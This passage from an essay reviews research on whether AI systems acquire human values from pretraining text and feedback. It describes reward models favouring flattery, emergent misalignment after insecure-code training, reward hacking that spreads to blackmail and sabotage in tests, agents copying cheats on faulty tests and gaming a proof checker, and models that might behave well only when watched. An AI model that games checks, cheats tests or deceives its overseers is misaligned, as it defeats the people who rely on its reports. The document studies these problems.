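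The formula also treats every request separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so training that makes kind replies to bad poems more likely will probably also affect replies about bad business plans. This can be useful, because nobody can rate replies to every possible request, but the formula doesn't predict how far the effect will spread or in what direction.

The scores themselves are unreliable. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe reward models that learn to favour long answers, certain layouts and flattery. People prefer detailed answers, for example, and detailed answers tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Following the scores more strongly then makes things worse. If the reward model in the example gave 2 points to flattery and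 1 to kindness, the model would flatter the poet almost every time at β = 5. (Many papers, including this one, use β for the strength of the penalty instead, so a large β there keeps the model closer to where it started.)

Finally, the formula treats the reward as separate from the base model. In practice, a reward model has to understand a reply to score it, so engineers usually build it from a pretrained language model. Pretraining can therefore affect the result in two ways, through the replies the base model starts with and the scores those replies get.

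### Love and freedom

Christian and colleagues investigated the second of these effects, using reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models. Some of them had noticed earlier that, for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

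To measure the difference, the researchers used psychologists' lists of words for studying two broad kinds of value. Agency covers the pursuit of one's own goals, with words such as "success", "ability" and "freedom". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friends". Ten leading reward models scored these words as answers to 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing and 27 versions of the question about the worst.

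The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as the greatest thing than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. Those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so the Llama-based models also rated love and friendship highly.

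Results were less clear for a second set of word lists, which covered authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Gemma-based reward models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based ones did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst thing. This looks more like a general tendency to rank certain words highly than like a value.

The same split between agency and communion appeared in the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained. Christian and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to find the reward that would turn one model into another. Apart from a constant, the reward for turning the first model into the second is ln(π₂/π₁)/β. They weighted the logarithm by how likely the models were to use each word, so that words neither would use didn't dominate. They compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models, the largest with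 70 billion weights, and in every pair the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with the size of the models. Such a reward exists for practically any pair of models, so it describes how they differ without explaining why.

### How much feedback it takes

The ten reward models came from several developers and differed in more than their starting points. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma that already followed instructions, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then held steady without closing. As it narrowed, the Gemma version came to give higher scores to agency words such as "choice", and the Llama version to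 communion words such as "families".

The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed with more data. The researchers trained on sets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, and the gap had nearly closed at around 100,000. But a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's did, and about 100,000 comparisons did not bring it into line with either. A different research team had also trained Llama and Gemma reward models on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still differed strikingly. That team's method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its biases too. Their result therefore shows that a lot of data doesn't guarantee convergence, but it isn't a clean test of how much data is enough.

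The content of the comparisons probably matters as well as their number. People who compare answers about computer code or holiday plans are rarely choosing between love and freedom, so most of their choices give little evidence about which word should score higher. A few thousand comparisons targeting the difference might close it faster than 100,000 general ones, though Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

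Scoring single words lets a program try every word in the vocabulary and find the highest score for certain. But it's a limited measure of values. Someone who names freedom as the greatest thing in the world may still advise a friend to stay at home and look after a sick parent. Language models also break text into tokens differently, which complicates comparisons between families. Christian and colleagues mention earlier work in which longer answers followed the same general pattern, but call this preliminary. Their experiments also measured the scores of reward models, which doesn't establish that assistants trained on those scores would treat people differently.

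Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on that step in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, because they tested the language models themselves. In their test, a baker asks an expert how a cake tasted, and the expert would give it, say, one star out of five. The model chooses the expert's reply from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to telling the truth, to making the baker feel good, and to appearing to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness.

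They started with Qwen and Llama models that already followed instructions, and trained each on two collections of feedback by two methods, making eight combinations. One method was reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the other was direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised harmlessness led both models to give more weight to the baker's feelings, while feedback that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led both to give more weight to information. Qwen generally gave more weight to information than Llama throughout training, whichever feedback it received.

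Under reinforcement learning, all the models did converge on one measure, projecting about the same balance between honesty and kindness. Murthy and colleagues also trained for only one pass through the feedback, so more training might have narrowed the other differences. Their results and those of Christian and colleagues both indicate that models keep traces of their starting point. Neither study can isolate which part of the starting point is responsible, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen come from different companies and differ in their training text, architecture and earlier instruction training.

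### Stories about AI

To isolate the effect of the text, researchers have to train networks that differ only in what they are trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four networks of 6.9 billion weights, at about $35,000 each. They wanted to know whether a network trained on text about treacherous AI systems becomes more likely to behave treacherously.

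The researchers trained one network on about 550 billion tokens, mostly ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of banned terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the documents, and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. They trained the last two networks on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents written by other language models, including invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. In one set the AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved well and the text explained why.

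The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. An answer counted as misaligned if it would help an AI with goals of its own, for example by deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles, blog posts and interviews. The researchers deliberately produced no documents for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks.

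All four networks then went through the same post-training, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then with direct preference optimisation on about 270,000 pairs of answers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers each network produced after post-training, when given no special instruction about how to behave.

| What the network read | Article questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
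|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The clearest result, in the last row, is that documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. The improvement carried over to questions with no matching documents. Most of it remained after post-training, though the network's score got slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and abusive language, and rarely AI systems seeking power. When instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", this network gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the network trained on ordinary text.

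The evidence that ordinary web text teaches misbehaviour is weaker. Random guessing would produce the misaligned answer half the time, so 45 per cent may reflect confusion more than a tendency to misbehave. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a network that always picked the first answer would also score 50 per cent. The network trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to favour one position, which could explain some of the gap between it and the filtered network.

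The effect of stories about badly behaved AI depended on when the network was trained on them. Stories spread throughout pretraining raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 45 to 51 per cent, and made no difference on the held-out questions. After post-training, this network gave misaligned answers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the network trained only on ordinary text. When the researchers added such stories only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining, the base model gave misaligned answers 67 per cent of the time. When they added the stories in a short extra stage at the very end, the rate was 74 per cent. After post-training, these networks still gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary network.

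Training on text about bad behaviour sometimes made a network worse and sometimes seemed to make it easier to correct. Tice and colleagues suggest that a network trained early on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would give post-training a clearer target. This is plausible, but they have no firm explanation. Misaligned answers from this network had already fallen sharply near the start of the last stage of pretraining, although the proportion of bad stories had not changed.

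OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up these experiments. In most of its settings, extra documents about misaligned AI improved later behaviour about as much as documents about aligned AI did. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from a network becoming familiar with the subject before it receives feedback. Similarly, a child who has heard many stories about thieves may understand being scolded for stealing more quickly than a child who has heard none, without having learned from them that theft is good.

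The results have other limits. Tice and colleagues trained only one network on each mixture, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. The good documents also closely resembled the test, and fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well. The good documents didn't protect against later bad training either, since all four networks became broadly misaligned after further training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports.

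### When feedback contradicts the text

The post-training in those experiments mostly concerned other subjects, so it seldom contradicted what the extra documents had taught. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when post-training does contradict the documents. In its fictional world, an AI dispatcher chooses which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a pretrained network of about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples of correct choices.

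In the first version, the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice in every example. The examples were therefore as ambiguous as the six cases of taking things, which fitted both "never take without consent" and "don't get caught". When the researchers later tested the network on choices where the charter and profit conflicted, it followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A second network, trained first on text about profit-seeking dispatchers and then on the same kind of examples, chose profit 92 per cent of the time. The difference came from the text each network had been trained on before the examples.

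Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The first network now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. It could still reproduce the charter's text, and its answers in conversation endorsed the charter about as often as before. The opposite change had a similar but smaller effect on the profit-seeking network, which dropped from 92 to 46 per cent.

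Each of the 164 examples bore directly on the choice between profit and the charter, while the 77,000 comparisons that could not remove Gemma's preference for love were general ones, which rarely bear on love and freedom. The two findings therefore need not conflict. In the formula, pretraining determines the odds between two replies when their rewards are the same, but it can lose its influence quickly when the rewards differ. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that earlier training on documents matters when feedback leaves a choice open. Two models went through identical later training but adopted different values because they had previously been trained on documents about different sets of principles.

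Feedback can also change behaviour well beyond the situations it covers. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models' behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in areas that the training had not covered. The text a network is trained on therefore doesn't fix its character before anyone gives it feedback, though it does influence which lesson the network learns when the feedback fits several.

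### Starting points and design

Human feedback changes the same weights that hold the network's knowledge, and the pretraining text already reflects the norms and omissions of whoever wrote and selected it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the common view that a base model is neutral and that companies only add a thin layer of politeness and refusals. Llama and Gemma differed over love and freedom before preference training, and the difference carried over into reward models trained only to represent what people prefer.

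Removing the troublesome material doesn't produce a neutral network either. The network that had read almost nothing about AI still gave misaligned answers to 31 per cent of the article questions. Tice and colleagues think it didn't know the relevant considerations, so it had to generalise from whatever else it had read. Nobody would want an assistant that was neutral in the sense of answering every question at random, because it would be as likely to choose deceiving its users as being honest with them.

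These results support the weak reading of the blank-slate objection. The same feedback has different effects on different networks, so the feedback is only part of the cause. The results also fit the fourth premise, that an AI lacks the structure it needs unless something puts it there, provided that a vast quantity of human writing can do so.

These results don't support the strong reading, that somebody must deliberately design the right structure. Gemma came to favour love, a recognisable human value, through its training, and there is no sign that anyone at Google decided it should. Tice and colleagues did set out to change a network's behaviour, but they did it by changing about 1 per cent of its training text, without writing a rule for detecting deception or a mechanism for disliking it. The effect extended to questions that no document had covered.

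It still helps if developers make some choices deliberately, and how specific those choices are can matter. Baines and colleagues gave a network documents about all seven rules of their charter but later gave it examples of only five. The network followed the other two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a network given no documents about the charter. It did worse when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them. Developers can evidently leave many details to the network, but they can't count on it to fill every gap as they would wish.

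The structure a network acquires from people is not necessarily good, since human writing contains swindlers and tyrants as well as love and freedom. Christian and colleagues argue that choosing a base model is as much a decision about values as about performance. Companies that build on Llama or Gemma make that decision even if they compare only price and speed.

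## Whether a model that understands human values also holds them

The fifth premise of the blank-slate objection is that supplying the right structure is a major part of the problem, so "let it learn" is not a solution. Some critics think language models are strong evidence against this premise, because they learned from text what people care about. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answer that learning what people care about was never the hard part.

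### What GPT-4 seemed to settle

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) is the fullest statement of the critics' case. It distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse: understanding human values, caring about them, and value identification, which lies between the two. Value identification means having an explicit function that people can use to find out how good any outcome would be. Understanding alone doesn't provide this, since an AI could understand human values but lie about them or stay silent.

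Barnett was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He agreed that nobody there had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but he collected passages in which they also expected value identification to be hard. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron and mentioned nothing else he cared about. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI.

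Unlike the broom, GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that it was on its way to judging outcomes about as well as an average person, and that engineers could use such judgements as the target for another system. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon reach this standard. He relied on general experience with GPT-4 and did not measure how often it agreed with people.

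Whether AI understands human values before it becomes powerful also matters. In 2010 someone told Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and he replied, "Well said." If that had been right, AI would have learned to discuss values too late to help anyone build a safe system. Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. Developers can now use a fairly weak system's grasp of values while they train a stronger one.

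### The reply, and what the 2008 essay said

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and it is hard to get anything into them. In his view, better predictions help with this no more than smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine.

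Soares likewise recalled that people had always expected an AI to read Wikipedia and work out human values, and wrote that "the hard bit is in making it care." But he agreed that one possible reason for pessimism does not apply to language models, namely that humanity would be completely foreign to a simple AI that had grown up with little exposure to people.

The original essay, *Detached Lever Fallacy*, only partly supports the claim that the argument was always about caring, because it doesn't distinguish between failing to understand human values and failing to care about them. Its program that stores the word "apple" lacks knowledge, while its paperclip maximiser with loving parents lacks a motive and might come to understand its parents very well. Yudkowsky attributed both failures to missing machinery. Networks have since learned much of the machinery for using words without anyone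 writing it, so the apple example is now much weaker. The paperclip example still holds, because a machine can learn a great deal about kindness in order to make more paperclips.

Bensinger argued that values are harder to instil than abilities because abilities support one another. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, so training that corrects one fault tends to correct the other. But an AI that has acquired half of human values is under no similar pressure to acquire the rest.

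A critic in the same discussion replied that trainers can supply the pressure. If half the training examples reward considerate behaviour, an inconsiderate model loses as many points as an ignorant one. A model that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned when lying is justified, will make mistakes in those cases, and training will correct them too. This is a good answer about behaviour in training, but it doesn't address Bensinger's other worry, that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well because it expects good behaviour to serve that goal. Such an AI would get the same score as one that cared about human values, so training would not favour one over the other.

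### The odds of alignment by default

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had already tried to estimate how likely a model is to understand human values and how likely it is to hold them. In *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020), he imagined a simulation of every molecule in a human body. It would predict everything the person did, so it would contain the person's values in some sense, but nobody could locate them in it. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest would contain trees, but nothing in it would be labelled "tree". Yet networks trained only to predict often have a simple internal signal for trees, sometimes the activity of a single unit.

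Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and discards the rest, such as the exact position of each molecule. A system with limited capacity needs such summaries to make predictions. Human values may also be a natural abstraction, because they affect so much of what people do. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

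Such a system then trains on feedback about what people want. Feedback is only a proxy for human values, but a network that already represents those values could score well by using that representation. It could score even better by modelling the people who give the feedback, including their mistakes. Wentworth's hopeful case therefore needs data good enough to pick out human values, but too noisy for the network to learn how the raters go wrong. He warned that such data may not exist. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 per cent if the simple representation exists. Multiplying by the 0.7 chance that it does gives 7 to 14 per cent. His own overall estimate was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

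Even on this relatively hopeful account, a model would probably come to understand human values but would be unlikely to hold them. Language models have since made such understanding look more likely. It still looks doubtful that a model would hold those values, because reward models that learn to favour flattery have picked up the kind of rating error that Wentworth was worried about.

A commenter on Barnett's post described the same difficulty in terms of simplicity bias. The more a network has learned about the world, the shorter the descriptions of both good and bad goals become. Suppose that in a network that has learned little, "be honest" takes 1,000 bits to specify and "seem honest to the raters" takes 995. In a network that has learned a lot, they take 20 and 15. The difference is 5 bits in both networks, so if each extra bit halves a goal's probability, seeming honest is 2⁵ = 32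 times as probable as being honest in both. These figures are invented, and the real difference could favour honesty. But a short description of human values helps only if no other goal that earns the same reward has a shorter one.

Others in the discussion thought that GPT-4 had at least made human values easy to refer to, since an AI could ask it what is good. One sceptic replied that an AI could also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, while a language model could follow every step of the AI's reasoning. But neither method gives the AI a reason to act on the answer.

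### The argument from evolution

Pessimists often point out that natural selection favoured humans who had many descendants, yet humans later invented contraception. They argue that if selection failed to make people want what it selected for, training may fail in the same way with AI.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution does not train brains directly. It changes genes, which build a brain with its own rewards, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. Those rewards never included the number of descendants. Even at two updates a second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. When the animal dies, most of what it learned disappears, and evolution makes one more small change to the genes. A woman in a city who uses contraception learned there from the start, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved, so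 her behaviour is poor evidence about how a trained network will act somewhere new.

Unlike natural selection, developers adjust the weights that produce a network's behaviour, and they can step in when they dislike what it is learning. Selection also could not have made early humans want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has concepts of honesty and helpfulness before its post-training begins.

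Pope also claims that a model's values depend much more on its training data than on its architecture or the details of the training procedure. If so, developers can influence a model's character by choosing that data, without having to design a mechanism for kindness. He sees more danger in AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because their values could gradually drift away from human ones.

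Pope's argument is convincing against the direct comparison with contraception. This removes one reason to expect failure, but it does not give a reason to expect success. The worry about raters' mistakes also remains, because it does not depend on evolution.

### Imitating a drunk

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the blank-slate objection in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a footnote about training on human text, on the page *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, they write, "An AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't thereby become drunk."

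Imitating a drunk person doesn't make a system drunk, because drunkenness takes alcohol, but a program that imitates a grandmaster well enough in every position is a grandmaster-level chess player. Kindness could be like either. If a machine behaved kindly in every situation, including when kindness worked against its other goals and nobody would find out, it would be safe in most of the ways people care about, whatever was going on inside. A con artist, however, is kind only until he gets access to the bank account. The footnote is therefore a good reason to test imitation outside the situations covered in training, but it gives no basis for predicting the results.

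Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's values will differ from ours, and cite as evidence that ChatGPT seems to lead mentally unwell people deeper into psychosis. This may have more to do with faulty feedback than with missing human structure. If users prefer answers that agree with them, a system trained on their preferences will learn to agree with delusions too, and many humans have learned to flatter for similar reasons.

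### What would count as evidence

Another commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Developers pretrain networks to predict text, but this fact about training doesn't establish what happens inside a network. The commenter also asked what people who claim that a model merely predicts preferences would expect to see if they were wrong.

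One participant, Max H, said he would accept that a complete digital copy of a human brain really cared about things. For anything else, he thought roughly human-level ability was probably necessary. By this standard, a weaker model's behaviour, good or bad, reveals little about values. Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences and their own rules, but he doubted that the caring would survive in much more powerful systems. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, without relying on separate filters for its inputs and outputs. This is a better standard because developers can test whether a model meets it.

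The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the book's central argument shortly before he joined Anthropic, complains that pessimists often count bad behaviour as evidence but not good behaviour. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has bad motives. You expect it to cheat on a certain test 60 per cent of the time if its motives are bad and 20 per cent of the time if they are good. Your estimate of the chance that it has bad motives should rise to 75 per cent if it cheats and fall to 33 per cent if it doesn't.

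How strongly good behaviour in a test counts as evidence of good values depends on the test. A clever model with bad motives might behave well whenever it suspected it was being watched, so good behaviour in an obvious test would be only weak evidence. But pessimists who rely on this explanation should also be careful about what they infer from bad behaviour in a test, since a clever model with bad motives would have hidden it.

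### Motives that need not be human

Carlsmith finds it plausible that current training methods produce AIs with strange motives, but he doesn't think this makes disaster nearly certain. An AI that decided the whole future on its own would need almost exactly the right values, because it would push any small error to an extreme. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as deceive their developers or resist being switched off. He thinks such AIs can be safe with less accurate motives.

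He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI might still be honest whenever it matters. Two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples, and we wouldn't conclude that one of them will lie the next time something unusual happens. Image-recognition systems make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human, but they are reliable enough on ordinary new photographs.

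The weakness of this proposal is that a powerful AI might search for gaps in its prohibitions. Suppose schmonesty fails to rule out one lie in every thousand. An AI that considers a single lie will almost certainly reject it, but an AI that searches through a million useful lies will find about a thousand that schmonesty permits. Carlsmith discusses this problem of an AI finding a harmful plan that its prohibitions don't quite cover. He also worries about how strong to make the prohibitions, since an AI can override weak ones and strong ones may make it too timid to be useful. He therefore wants developers to limit what AIs are able to do as well as what they want to do. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people.

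If Carlsmith is right, an AI needs much less structure than the strong reading of the objection suggests, because it only has to recognise and refuse a limited range of actions, not care about everything people care about. Yudkowsky also thinks that traits such as accepting correction are a better target than the whole of human morality. But he wrote in reply to Barnett's post that the training text doesn't contain these traits, because humans don't have them. Someone answered that people constantly write about following instructions and deferring to others. That writing is enough for a network to learn the concept, but experiments are needed to show whether post-training can turn it into a dependable motive.

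### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of humanity. They then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects, including what it wished for. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

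In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour did not appear. In the original experiment, the network therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code, and applied it elsewhere.

This result depended on both feedback and structure. The feedback was bad by design, so the model predictably became worse at writing safe code. The spread to other subjects depended on associations the network already had, much as a child's response to an upbringing depends on the child. Yudkowsky had said that someone would have to build this kind of dependence into an AI deliberately, but here it came from training. Still, the result is not very reassuring, because a few thousand examples were enough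 to damage a model that had seemed well behaved.

Something similar can happen when nobody intends to teach bad behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning by exploiting flaws in how a program scored their work. Once they cheated successfully in more than 2 per cent of their attempts, they also began to do worse on every test of misalignment, including scenarios that gave them opportunities for blackmail and sabotage. Two Claude models that Anthropic had released showed no misalignment on the same tests.

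The researchers could weaken the link between cheating and other misconduct by adding a line to the model's instructions saying that cheating was acceptable. Their explanation, which *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes, is that pretraining had taught the model to associate the two, so it comes to act like a wrongdoer if it cheats against its instructions but not if it cheats with permission. The feedback caused the original fault by rewarding cheating. The structure the network had learned from human text then broadened the damage, so learning from people how bad characters behave can make a network behave worse.

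### Agents that copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents solved programming problems, each of which had one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. Agents working in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

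| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Team record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Team record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Team record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem with an empty record, after an empty record the first time | 32% |

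Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission. A single line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports this explanation. The record also shows agents a method that works, when every honest solution has failed. This would explain why most still copied the cheat after the audit.

The agents did not learn to cheat from feedback during the experiments, because their weights stayed fixed. Their earlier training may have rewarded passing tests too heavily, though Vaid did not test this. The results are poor evidence that the agents lacked human structure, because people also break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. Language models may well have picked up this tendency from human writing. To be honest under pressure, an AI may need to be less like people in this respect.

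The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating among agents working alone when it asked models to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system without going outside set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, Claude 4.7 Opus cheated in 9.1 per cent and three of OpenAI's models in between 11.4 and 14.1 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks that training techniques substantially affect cheating and that ability alone doesn't explain it, which points towards feedback as a cause.

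When AISI asked the models about their attempts to cheat, they called their behavior wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, and the institute thinks some of them may really have misunderstood the rules. So even models that can discuss ethics fluently may have cheated in some cases because they didn't know what people wanted. Such misunderstandings are easier to correct than bad motives, but it is hard to tell the two apart by asking the models.

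### Good conduct in new situations

In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, though a sample of this size can't rule out a cheating rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. Reporting the test is better evidence of honesty than not copying the cheat, since a model might not copy it because it couldn't make it work. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain why the models behaved differently. If so, better feedback can produce honest behaviour without new built-in structure.

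This model's record is limited evidence. Anthropic may have trained it on similar faulty tests, in which case the situation wasn't new to it. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model. He mentions another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating was also easier to stop than one might expect from the 94 per cent figure. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, only 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. Vaid also put agents into networks of 256 with no labels on anyone's work. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The agents evidently had some disposition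 to follow the rule, which a reminder could strengthen and a bad example could weaken.

Some agents opposed cheating more actively in a Google DeepMind experiment where 100 AI agents worked on mathematical proofs. The agents were told not to cheat, but 14 per cent did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a way to get false proofs past the automatic checker, and the group used a shared library to "solve" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. But about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked the false proofs, warned other agents, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but failed to stop the cheating because they couldn't enforce the rules. The checker gave faulty feedback when it accepted false proofs, and the whistleblowers show that such feedback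 doesn't corrupt every agent exposed to it.

The most direct evidence that good conduct can generalise comes from training experiments. Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad improvements by rewarding beneficial behaviour, roughly the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found with insecure code. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI improved its choices on written questions. Both results count against the claim that a network trained on human text lacks the structure to learn from a good upbringing. The result from Tice and colleagues is weaker evidence about what such a network would do with real power, because the model had nothing to gain from a wrong answer.
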